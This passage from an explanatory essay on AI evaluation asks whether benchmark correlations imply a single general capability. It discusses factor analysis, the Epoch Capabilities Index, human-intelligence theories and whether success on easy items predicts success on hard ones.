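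The Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis disagree about one of Krakauer's own tables, which covers nine models and six benchmarks. The Kaiser criterion keeps the second eigenvalue, 1.49, which gives two factors. Parallel analysis gives only one, because 1.49 is below the threshold of 1.92 that shuffled data exceeded in 5% of cases. This doesn't rule out a second factor. With so few models, the threshold is high enough that a real but modest second factor would usually miss it.

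Other rules consider how well a model with a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and it indicated three factors. For Ilić and Gignac, parallel analysis suggested one factor, though they note that it gets the number wrong in about a quarter of cases. A one-factor model scored 0.81 on a fit index where they wanted at least 0.95, and a two-factor model did little better. They eventually got an acceptable fit by combining a general factor with the narrower knowledge and reading factor, and by letting three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained.

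The disagreement is smaller than the counts suggest, because the same table can be described as three related abilities or as one general ability with some structure underneath. The data behind the three-factor result also contain one dominant dimension. By the formula given earlier, when 27 tasks have a mean correlation of 0.56, the first component must carry at least 58% of the variance. The three factors were positively correlated, at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22, though the last could be zero.

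Correlations that remain after subtracting the first component need careful interpretation, because the subtraction itself can make them negative. When Krakauer subtracted it from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the mean of the ten was −0.24. He interprets such negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one capability at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above average on one benchmark must therefore be below average on others. With five benchmarks of similar spread, this alone forces the mean correlation to about −0.25.

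The positive correlations that remained after the subtraction are more informative. MATH (competition problems) still correlated with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) at 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) correlated with HumanEval (programming) at 0.53. This pattern could reflect a second dimension, but 19 models aren't enough to establish one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch takes the high correlations as a reason to summarise each model in one number. The method behind its index appears in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It addresses a practical problem: benchmarks wear out quickly, so an old model and a new one have often taken no test in common. The formula is

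$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the item response formula with a slope added and a whole benchmark in place of an item. $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the benchmark's items vary in difficulty, and it is steep when they are all about equally hard.

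Ho and colleagues estimated all of these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark link the two, and a chain of such links can connect models that were never given the same test. The scores determine only relative positions, so the researchers set the benchmark WinoGrande to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, they estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a difference of only ten points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, it would predict about 6% and 61%.

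The method assumes that one number can represent a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case", and that they chose it for simplicity. The fitted formula still works fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The estimated capabilities also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of a rather different measure, the time horizon, while scores on single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%.

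The prediction errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch later explored this contrast and called it "Claudiness". The method is also least reliable on the hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the curve is flat, so very different difficulties predict almost the same scores. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

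Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

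Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example of differences that don't show in the overall index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch also computes versions of the index for particular domains. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the slightly weaker one.

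Small differences like these may also be within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138. Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a better-justified way to estimate the uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) is an early criticism of the change. The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Anyone fitting the curve therefore has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones and choose how much lower. That choice will matter more as models reach perfect scores on more benchmarks.

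Despite these disputes, models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. Correlations between benchmarks are mostly or entirely positive for both small and large models, and in samples from GPT-3's generation to recent ones. They stay positive in the one study that removed the effect of release date. If scores are spread roughly along a bell curve, Epoch's median rank correlation of 0.73 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about three times out of four.

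## Does a general factor mean that one ability drives all the tests?

Scores on different benchmarks rise together closely enough that one number per model captures most of the variation. That number could reflect a common cause, as temperature does, or only summarize the scores, as an economic index does. A factor analysis of readings from many poor thermometers in different places will produce a single factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also condenses many figures into one, but it doesn't make any company profitable. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use these two comparisons in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* to ask what the general factor in human intelligence is. Krakauer makes the same distinction between psychometric g, a statistical regularity, and psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. The regularity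 is well established in people, but psychologists still disagree about whether a single capacity explains it.

The difference matters for the common-ability assumption. If one ability drives all the scores, more of it should help with the hard items too. If the factor is only an index, a higher value means only that scores on these tests went up, and we can't infer anything about other tasks from it.

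A factor also describes how test-takers differ, not how any one of them works. The amount of training may explain much of the difference between chess players, but we could know this and still understand little about how a player chooses a move.

### Three explanations from human psychology

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. Later psychologists proposed more concrete causes, such as the speed of information processing, working memory or brain size. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) notes that there is good evidence that these matter, but that none is generally accepted as the single cause.

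Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed that tests can correlate without any such cause. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent processes, and a person's score on a test is the sum of how well 60 of them work. Two tests that each draw on a random 60 will share about 36. If all the processes vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the number that each uses:

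$$r=\frac{36}{60}=0.6$$

Every pair of tests will correlate at about 0.6, so a factor analysis will produce one strong factor. Yet among twelve such tests, there is probably no process that all twelve use.

Critics of this sampling theory, including the psychologist Arthur Jensen, pointed out that some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, even though such tests should involve few processes. Brain damage also sometimes causes very specific impairments, while the theory seems to predict general ones. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues are not sure that these observations are robust.

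The 2006 paper proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The model comes from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit each other:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+\frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\,x_j$$

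Here $x_i$ is the level of process $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach alone. $M_{ij}$ is how much process $j$ helps process $i$. Growth stops when

$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\,x_j$$

so each process ends at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent, so a person with a high limit for one process was no more likely to have a high limit for another. Every link between processes had a strength of 0.05. A typical process ended at about 12, of which 9 came from the other 15 processes. The correlations between processes were close to 0.5, and a model with a single factor fitted the data well. One simulated person might score highly because of exceptional limits for memory and another because of exceptional limits for language, but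 the links spread the advantage to the other processes.

The researchers also simulated Spearman's explanation by removing the links and making the limits correlate at 0.5, and the results were nearly identical. In the simplest case, where all links are equal, mutualism and a single common cause imply exactly the same correlations, so more scores of the same kind could not tell us which is correct.

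Following people over time can help tell the three explanations apart. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, and it fitted the changes better than the rival accounts. But the study covered only one pair of abilities in one age group, and all three explanations could be partly right.

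### What each would predict for AI systems

If Spearman's explanation held for AI, improving the common ability would raise scores on every test that depends on it, including tests of skills that developers never trained. The common ability might come from something that models share, such as their architecture or the task of predicting text. Models would then solve the unsolved parts of a benchmark by gaining more of the same ability.

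In Thomson's explanation, the small processes could be facts, procedures or habits such as reading a multiple-choice question correctly. Training for one test would raise scores on others to the extent that they use the same processes. By the formula above, Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks would require each benchmark to use nearly three-quarters of all the processes on which models differ. This may be realistic, since models learn from overlapping text and benchmarks often share a format. But a task that needs a process no other task uses could stay unsolved while the general factor rises.

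Mutualism would predict that skills help one another during training. If learning to program made it easier to learn mathematics, programming practice early in training would improve mathematics more than the same practice at the end. A skill the model hadn't mastered would benefit from progress elsewhere only if it was linked to the skills that improved and had already begun to grow. The second condition follows from the equation, in which a process that starts at exactly zero stays there regardless of the others.

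Developers can test these predictions by taking two copies of a model, training one further on a single skill, and comparing the copies on everything else. Psychologists can't run this experiment on people. Correlations across finished models are a poor substitute for it, partly because the models differ in many ways at once.

### How time and scale create a factor

One of those differences is the release date. Suppose a developer releases five models in succession, and they score as follows on two skills:

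| Release | Skill A | A minus its trend | Skill B | B minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +1.2 | 12 | +2 |
| 2 | 28 | −2.4 | 29 | −1 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 48 | −2 |
| 4 | 72 | +2.4 | 69 | −1 |
| 5 | 88 | −1.2 | 92 | +2 |

The correlation between the two skills is 0.996, so a single component explains 99.8% of the variance. But both skills improved steadily, with best-fit lines rising by 19.6 points per release for A and 20 for B. After subtracting these lines, the remaining variations in A and B have a correlation of exactly zero, so the near-perfect correlation reflects only the steady improvement. Two teams working independently, one on A and the other on B, could have produced these scores.

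A single growing ability could also have produced them. Subtracting the trend removes the effect of that ability along with any coincidence in timing, so the zero correlation that remains isn't evidence against a common cause. It only means that the five models provide no evidence for one beyond the shared rise. There is more evidence in real models. In Krakauer's sample of 19, the release-date trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of five benchmarks, but the remainders still correlated at 0.71 on average.

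Test scores can also correlate because many models are built from the same base model. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and warn that many entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models. If fifty entries are built from a strong base model and fifty from a weak one, almost any two tests will correlate highly across the hundred, though the data amount to little more than a comparison of two models.

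Model size may also explain some of the correlation between tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. When Kearns subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

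Much of the shared variance therefore remains. By the formula in the previous section, the first component of 19 tests with an average correlation of 0.64 must account for at least 66% of the variance. At an average correlation of 0.48, it must still account for at least 51%. But the number of parameters is only a rough measure of scale, because it leaves out how much text a model learned from and how good that text was. A fuller correction might lower the correlation further.

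Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. In his simplest model of the data, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it rose with size. In his preferred model, which includes size explicitly and allows for S-shaped curves, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the curves but not size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curves, rather than the inclusion of size, seem to have broken up the dominant factor. The factors could also correlate with one another, so splitting one into three doesn't rule out a general dimension behind them.

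Even if model size explained the whole factor, it would still be unclear whether larger models have more of one ability that every task uses or just have room for more unrelated skills. Kearns says his model can't establish causes.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the leaderboard and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of its six benchmarks. The general factor rose very consistently with model size. But a version with six unrelated factors and no general one predicted held-out answers almost as well, with an average error of 0.22 against 0.21. It did worse on a standard measure of fit. Under every structure, some items were more closely related than the factors could explain. They also found that gains from scaling on one benchmark can accompany losses on another, which would be odd if size only increased a single ability.

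### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham illustrates these possibilities with two hypothetical worlds in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and each takes completely unrelated work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do the work for all of them, and benchmark scores look much the same as in the deep world.

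AI has resembled each of them at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and couldn't do anything else. But early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

To see what remains after the general dimension, Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, keeping benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and all the weights he lists for it are positive. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and other long tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

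He reads this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and had not invested similarly in mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics. If a single ability drove all the tests, the focus on coding should have improved the models' mathematics too. Those models were from 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 scores in the previous section show the same pattern, with Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software engineering and behind it on mathematics.

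Burnham is cautious about this evidence. The second component was only borderline significant when he compared it with random data. He also had to fill in missing scores from similar models, which probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are. He considers developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries stronger evidence, but even that would be compatible with good transfer from each of those areas to the rest.

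His proposed test is to find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and see whether its scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks where the top models do badly also get more attention, so a collection of well-known exceptions would be a biased sample.

The two worlds lead to different forecasts for an unsolved part of a benchmark. In the deep world, models should solve it as general progress continues, whether or not anyone works on it. In the contingent world, a developer has to invest in solving it. It could be solved quickly once a developer targets it and has suitable training data, or stay unsolved for years because nobody does. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can cover this way. He expects capabilities to keep improving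 broadly in that world too, but only as long as the investment continues.

### Why human correlations may not carry over

In people, skills tend to go together, so an employer who sees that someone can answer graduate-level physics questions doesn't need to check whether they can solve a simple visual puzzle. They almost certainly can. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies psychologists' methods to AI but describes the analogy as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". Even if models' scores on all the tests are positively correlated (a "positive manifold"), the correlations don't have to link the same skills in the same order as they do in people.

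The order of difficulty is often reversed between people and models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those of the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and near chance on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale of ability can place both groups correctly, because people would have to rank above these models to explain the puzzle scores and below them to explain the science scores.

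A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore uses four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It also includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. On scientific knowledge, the best models score above every human group. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the top model scores about 95%, compared with 81% for experts in the field and 22% for skilled people from outside it. On abstract puzzles, the best models of August 2026 had probably passed the average adult but not the experts.

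The details of this index are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the fit didn't produce a single set of scales until its designers added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Because of that assumption, the index can't test whether abilities are correlated in people. Even with that assumption, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the models were still below the average adult on puzzles. The reversal is visible in the raw scores, so it doesn't depend on the fit.

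Mixing people and models can reverse the correlation found within each group, as an invented example shows. Two people score 90 and 95 on puzzles and 22 and 40 on science, while two models score 20 and 60 on puzzles and 80 and 94 on science. Within each pair, whoever is better at puzzles is also better at science, but across all four the correlation between the two scores is −0.75. A general factor therefore describes a particular population of test-takers, and the population of AI models is unusual. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly. A new training method could change which skills go together.

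### Tasks that every system fails

As the previous section noted, a task that every system fails has no variation in its scores, so it drops out of any factor analysis. Its correlation with the other tasks is undefined rather than low, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. This is the most serious limit on the general factor, and it would remain even with perfect data on thousands of independent models.

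Items that no system solves don't affect a benchmark's correlation with other tests, which is easy to miss when the total scores are respectable. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones that no system solves. Each system's total is just its score on the easy items, so the total correlates with every other test exactly as the easy items alone would. The benchmark may correlate very closely with the general factor, and an analyst may describe it as a good measure of general capability, even though the hard items contributed nothing to that result.

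So we can't tell from a strong general factor what the hard items require. They may need more of the ability that the solved tests share, or they may need a sub-skill that every current system lacks. Factor analysis uses only differences between systems, so it can't detect a sub-skill that they all lack equally.

A weaker version of the problem affects tests near the floor or ceiling. Suppose a benchmark has 50 items, and the models' true success rates average 2% with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.5 points. Luck in which items a model solves adds noise of about 2 points, more than the real differences between models. Even if the benchmark measured exactly the same ability as an error-free test, scores on the two would correlate at only about 0.6. If the models averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation would be about 0.9.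 An average of 98% causes the same problem as 2%, because the models then differ only in a few failures.

A benchmark can therefore look like a test of something separate when it is merely too hard or too easy for the models tested. In Burnham's analysis, the hardest tier of FrontierMath had the smallest listed weight on the general component, 0.19, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. That could reflect a distinct mathematical ability, or just that few of the models could solve any of it. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro and suggested that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But only recent models have scores on MMLU-Pro, and they tend to bunch near the top of HumanEval, which could also explain the low correlation.

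A task enters the analysis only once some systems can solve it and others can't. By then, we already know that AI systems can make some progress on it. Forecasting progress before that point requires looking at items nearly as hard as the task and checking whether the systems that solve them are the ones that did best on the easier items.

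## Does success on easy items predict success on hard ones?

Under the one-parameter formula from item response theory, a model's score on easy items implies its score on hard ones. A model with an ability of 0 solves 90% of easy items with a difficulty of −2.2, and should solve 10% of hard items with a difficulty of +2.2. If its ability rises by 1, it should solve 96% of the easy items and 23% of the hard ones. Someone who saw only the six-point gain on the easy items could infer that the model's score on the hard ones had more than doubled.

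Suppose instead that the hard items also need a second ability, which the model lacks. Its score on the easy items rises from 90% to 96% as before, but its score on the hard items stays at zero. The easy-item scores are the same in both cases, so testing the model on more easy items will never show which case applies.

Testing the improved model on hard items can show whether it lacks a separate ability, provided the items are within reach. If it had a 23% chance on each item, it would fail all of 20 hard items only about one time in 200, so a score of zero would be strong evidence that it lacks such an ability. But at a difficulty of 6, the formula gives it less than a 1% chance on each item, so it would probably fail all 20 even if it only needed more of the ability it already has.

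Even when a single ability determines success on every item, scores on easy items predict scores on hard ones imprecisely, because easy items measure strong models poorly. On a test of 100 easy items, a score of 96% has a standard error of about two points. A true rate of 94% would imply 16% on the hard items, while a true rate of 98% would imply 38%.

### What the extrapolation assumes

Predicting success on hard items from success on easy ones assumes that both depend on a common ability, that all the items fit on one difficulty scale, and that their order on that scale is the same for every system. Some systems must also have solved some of the hard items, because otherwise there is no evidence of where those items lie on the scale. The unsolved part of a benchmark doesn't meet this last condition, because no system has solved any of it.

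A few successes also help show how quickly the chance of solving an item rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a two-parameter formula that gives each item its own slope, called its discrimination. For the hard items at +2.2, if discrimination is 0.5, raising the model's ability from 0 to 1 raises its success rate from 25% to 35%. If discrimination is 2, the same improvement raises it from 1% to 8%. Items with low discrimination are often defective, and the paper found that many had wrong labels.

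Defective items cause a further problem, because a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-parameter formula that includes a guessing rate and a "feasibility", the highest chance of success that even a very strong model can have on an item. Repeated failures by strong models can fit two explanations. The item may be hard, in which case better models should eventually solve it, or it may have low feasibility, for instance because the answer key is wrong, in which case they will keep failing.

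The team fitted this formula to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. The team concluded that the benchmarks don't challenge the strongest models. Some of the low difficulties may also come from the formula itself, if strong models' failures were fitted as low feasibility rather than high difficulty. Either way, we can learn little from the fitted scale about items harder than those models can solve.

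### Do systems agree on which items are hard?

People usually judge the difficulty of an item by how hard it would be for a person. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text editing. The researchers estimated human difficulty from features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and checked these measures against the expectations of human participants.

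Success rates fell as items got harder for humans, for nearly every model and task. But the models also made mistakes on very easy items, so success on hard items did not guarantee success on easier ones. Some models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, yet might fail to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was easy science questions, where GPT-4 was almost perfect.

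These models are old. In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples of the same problem from four 2024 models, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The examples are anecdotal, so they do not show how often such failures happened in those models or how often they happen in 2026 models.

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 pairs of easy and hard questions in mathematics, programming and following instructions. GPT-4 rewrote each easy question into a harder one, and human annotators checked and corrected the result. Solving the hard question had to require everything the easy one did and something more. For example, an easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version is how many windows those bedrooms have if each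 has two.

The researchers sampled answers repeatedly to estimate each model's chance of solving each question. Their consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy question in a pair, given that it has solved the hard one:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\sum_i P(\text{easy}_i)\,P(\text{hard}_i)}{\sum_i P(\text{hard}_i)}$$

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, with 96.8% in mathematics, 91.8% in following instructions and 88.1% in programming. It failed easy questions for reasons such as misreading the question or being distracted by irrelevant information.

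The consistency score measures how likely a model is to solve the easy question in a pair if it solves the hard one. Multiplying the score by the ratio of hard accuracy to easy accuracy gives the chance of solving the hard question after solving the easy one, which is what a forecast needs. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo had an 80.8% chance of solving a hard question overall and about an 83% chance if it had solved the easy version. In mathematics, Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, had an 8.1% chance overall and about an 11% chance if it had solved the easy version. Success on the easy question was therefore a weak predictor of whether the same model would solve the hard one.

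A model's average over many easy questions is more informative. The formula is simple to test on the mathematics results because Yang and colleagues published easy and hard scores for every model. In the table below, the gap in difficulty between the two groups comes from the scores of Llama 2 7B, which got 34.3% on the easy questions and 4.7% on the hard ones. The forecasts for the other models use only that gap and their easy scores.

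| Model | Easy score | Forecast for hard | Actual hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 8% | 8.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.5% | 18% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.9% | 39% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.9% | 64% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.2% | 71% | 92.8% |

The forecast is almost exact for the model closest in ability but far too low for the strong ones, probably because occasional misreadings or faulty questions keep even a strong model below 100% on the easy items. If the highest achievable score were 97%, a score of 96.2% would be nearly perfect, and the forecast for GPT-4 Turbo would rise to about 90%. This was also a favourable case for extrapolation, since the hard questions mostly needed more steps of a familiar kind.

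### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

Researchers can also order items by which models solve them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for six datasets, using published results from more than 4,000 models for each. They fitted the one-parameter formula and sorted each dataset's items into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then tested Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fitting. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the order of difficulty also held for models outside the original sample.

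Human measures of difficulty hardly matched this order. The highest rank correlation was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in MATH. Difficulty had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, but only −0.08 in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that models succeed less often on items that are harder for people. The range of items probably explains part of the conflict. The earlier tests included sums of one to a hundred digits, and almost any measure of difficulty will identify the hardest items in a range that wide. Exam questions vary much less, so the ones that are hard for people can easily differ from the ones that are hard for models. If a benchmark's designers label its items easy or hard by human standards, forecasters should first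 check that models do worse on the hard ones.

### Does training on easy items help with hard ones?

Kordi and colleagues used their ten groups mainly to study training. They used seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained a copy of each model on the questions and answers from one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared the results with the model's scores before training.

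The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty from the training group grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. For example, when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, it did well on the neighbouring groups but poorly from about the middle of the range upwards. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also weak. In BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest questions made the model worse on easy ones. Arithmetic was a partial exception, since the Qwen models transferred moderately well between levels of GSM8K, though the Llama models mostly did not.

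The largest gains shifted with the difficulty of the training group, which does not fit the one-parameter formula. If training simply raised a model's ability, scores would rise in every group, and the largest gains would come on items the model was already close to solving, whichever group it was trained on. Some of what the models learned from easy questions seems to have been specific to easy questions.

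However, the experiment used small models and little data. A tenth of the smallest dataset is about 76 questions. Developers of frontier models train on far more data and mix levels of difficulty. Earlier experiments by Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard test questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the use of human difficulty ratings and only two or three levels, which may have put many questions that are similarly difficult for models into different levels. They note that Hase and colleagues also suggested that the benefit of training on easy data may decline when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large.

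The study is therefore a reason not to assume that practice on easy items will improve performance on hard ones. It does not settle whether a stronger model's easy scores predict its hard scores. They could do so even if neither score caused the other, because different kinds of training could raise both.

### Predicting answers to new questions

A forecast is more useful if it predicts which items a model will solve. Researchers usually measure how well a method does this with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the method assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model solves than to a randomly chosen item that it fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

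The simplest version of the task is to fill gaps in a table of results, where other models have already answered each item. *Lost in Benchmarks?* predicted about 80% of the missing answers correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for traditional ways of fitting the four-parameter formula. Success is harder to predict on an item that no model has attempted, because there are no results from which to estimate its difficulty.

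Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, classified each item by the abilities it requires rather than by its difficulty. They divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving, and used a language model under expert supervision to label items from three benchmarks. From the results of 41 models, they estimated each model's strength in each ability, then predicted whether it would correctly answer a held-out random 10% of the items. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 between benchmarks.

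They report that a formula with a single ability reached only 0.5, but this comparison is weak evidence about how many abilities there are. All held-out items received the same default difficulty, so the single-ability formula gave a model the same chance of success on each and could not rank them. The held-out items were also no harder than the rest on average. The result is better evidence for prediction across topics than for prediction from easy items to harder ones.

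Predictions can fail when the topic changes more sharply. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) predicted success from the wording of each question, across 11 kinds of task, from factual recall to mathematics. The method worked well within one kind of task. When they trained it on one kind and tested it on another, it still often predicted which models would do better on a given question, but its predictions of which questions a given model would solve were close to chance. The published figures are 90th-percentile results, so typical performance was worse.

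Because scores on different tests are positively correlated, it is fairly easy to predict that a strong model will do better than a weak one on a new question. It doesn't follow that the strong model will solve the question, since both models may fail it.

### Scales of difficulty that do not depend on results

One attempt to solve the problem rates the difficulty of every item before any system has tried it. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual a task is, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. The rated collection is called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

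A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B on natural science, where it solved 62% of the relevant items and had an ability of 4.3. Adding many more items at level 5 would lower its average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

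Separate scales can also explain why one model does well on some reasoning tests and badly on others. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical item has demands of 2 or less on those scales, but 13.3% on the hard half of the olympiad problem set OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 or 5. It scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy half of OlymMATH (61.8%), although GPQA required less reasoning. GPQA also requires specialised scientific knowledge, which a single scale of reasoning difficulty would not measure.

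The ADeLe Team trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using an item's demand levels as input. The team reported AUCs of 0.78 to 0.88 for new items from tasks in the predictor's training data, and 0.73 to 0.85 for items from other tasks. The average fell only from about 0.82 to 0.80. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that predictions can carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

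Unfamiliar tasks aren't necessarily harder, though. According to the preprint, predictions may be less accurate when an item's demands are far above or below a model's abilities. The rubrics' 18 scales also may not cover everything an unsolved item requires. If GPT-4o's ratings of the item left out a necessary ability, the predictor wouldn't account for it either. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that models have advanced a great deal since the first version appeared in early 2025, and has called for new versions of the scales.

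### Crossed profiles on FrontierMath

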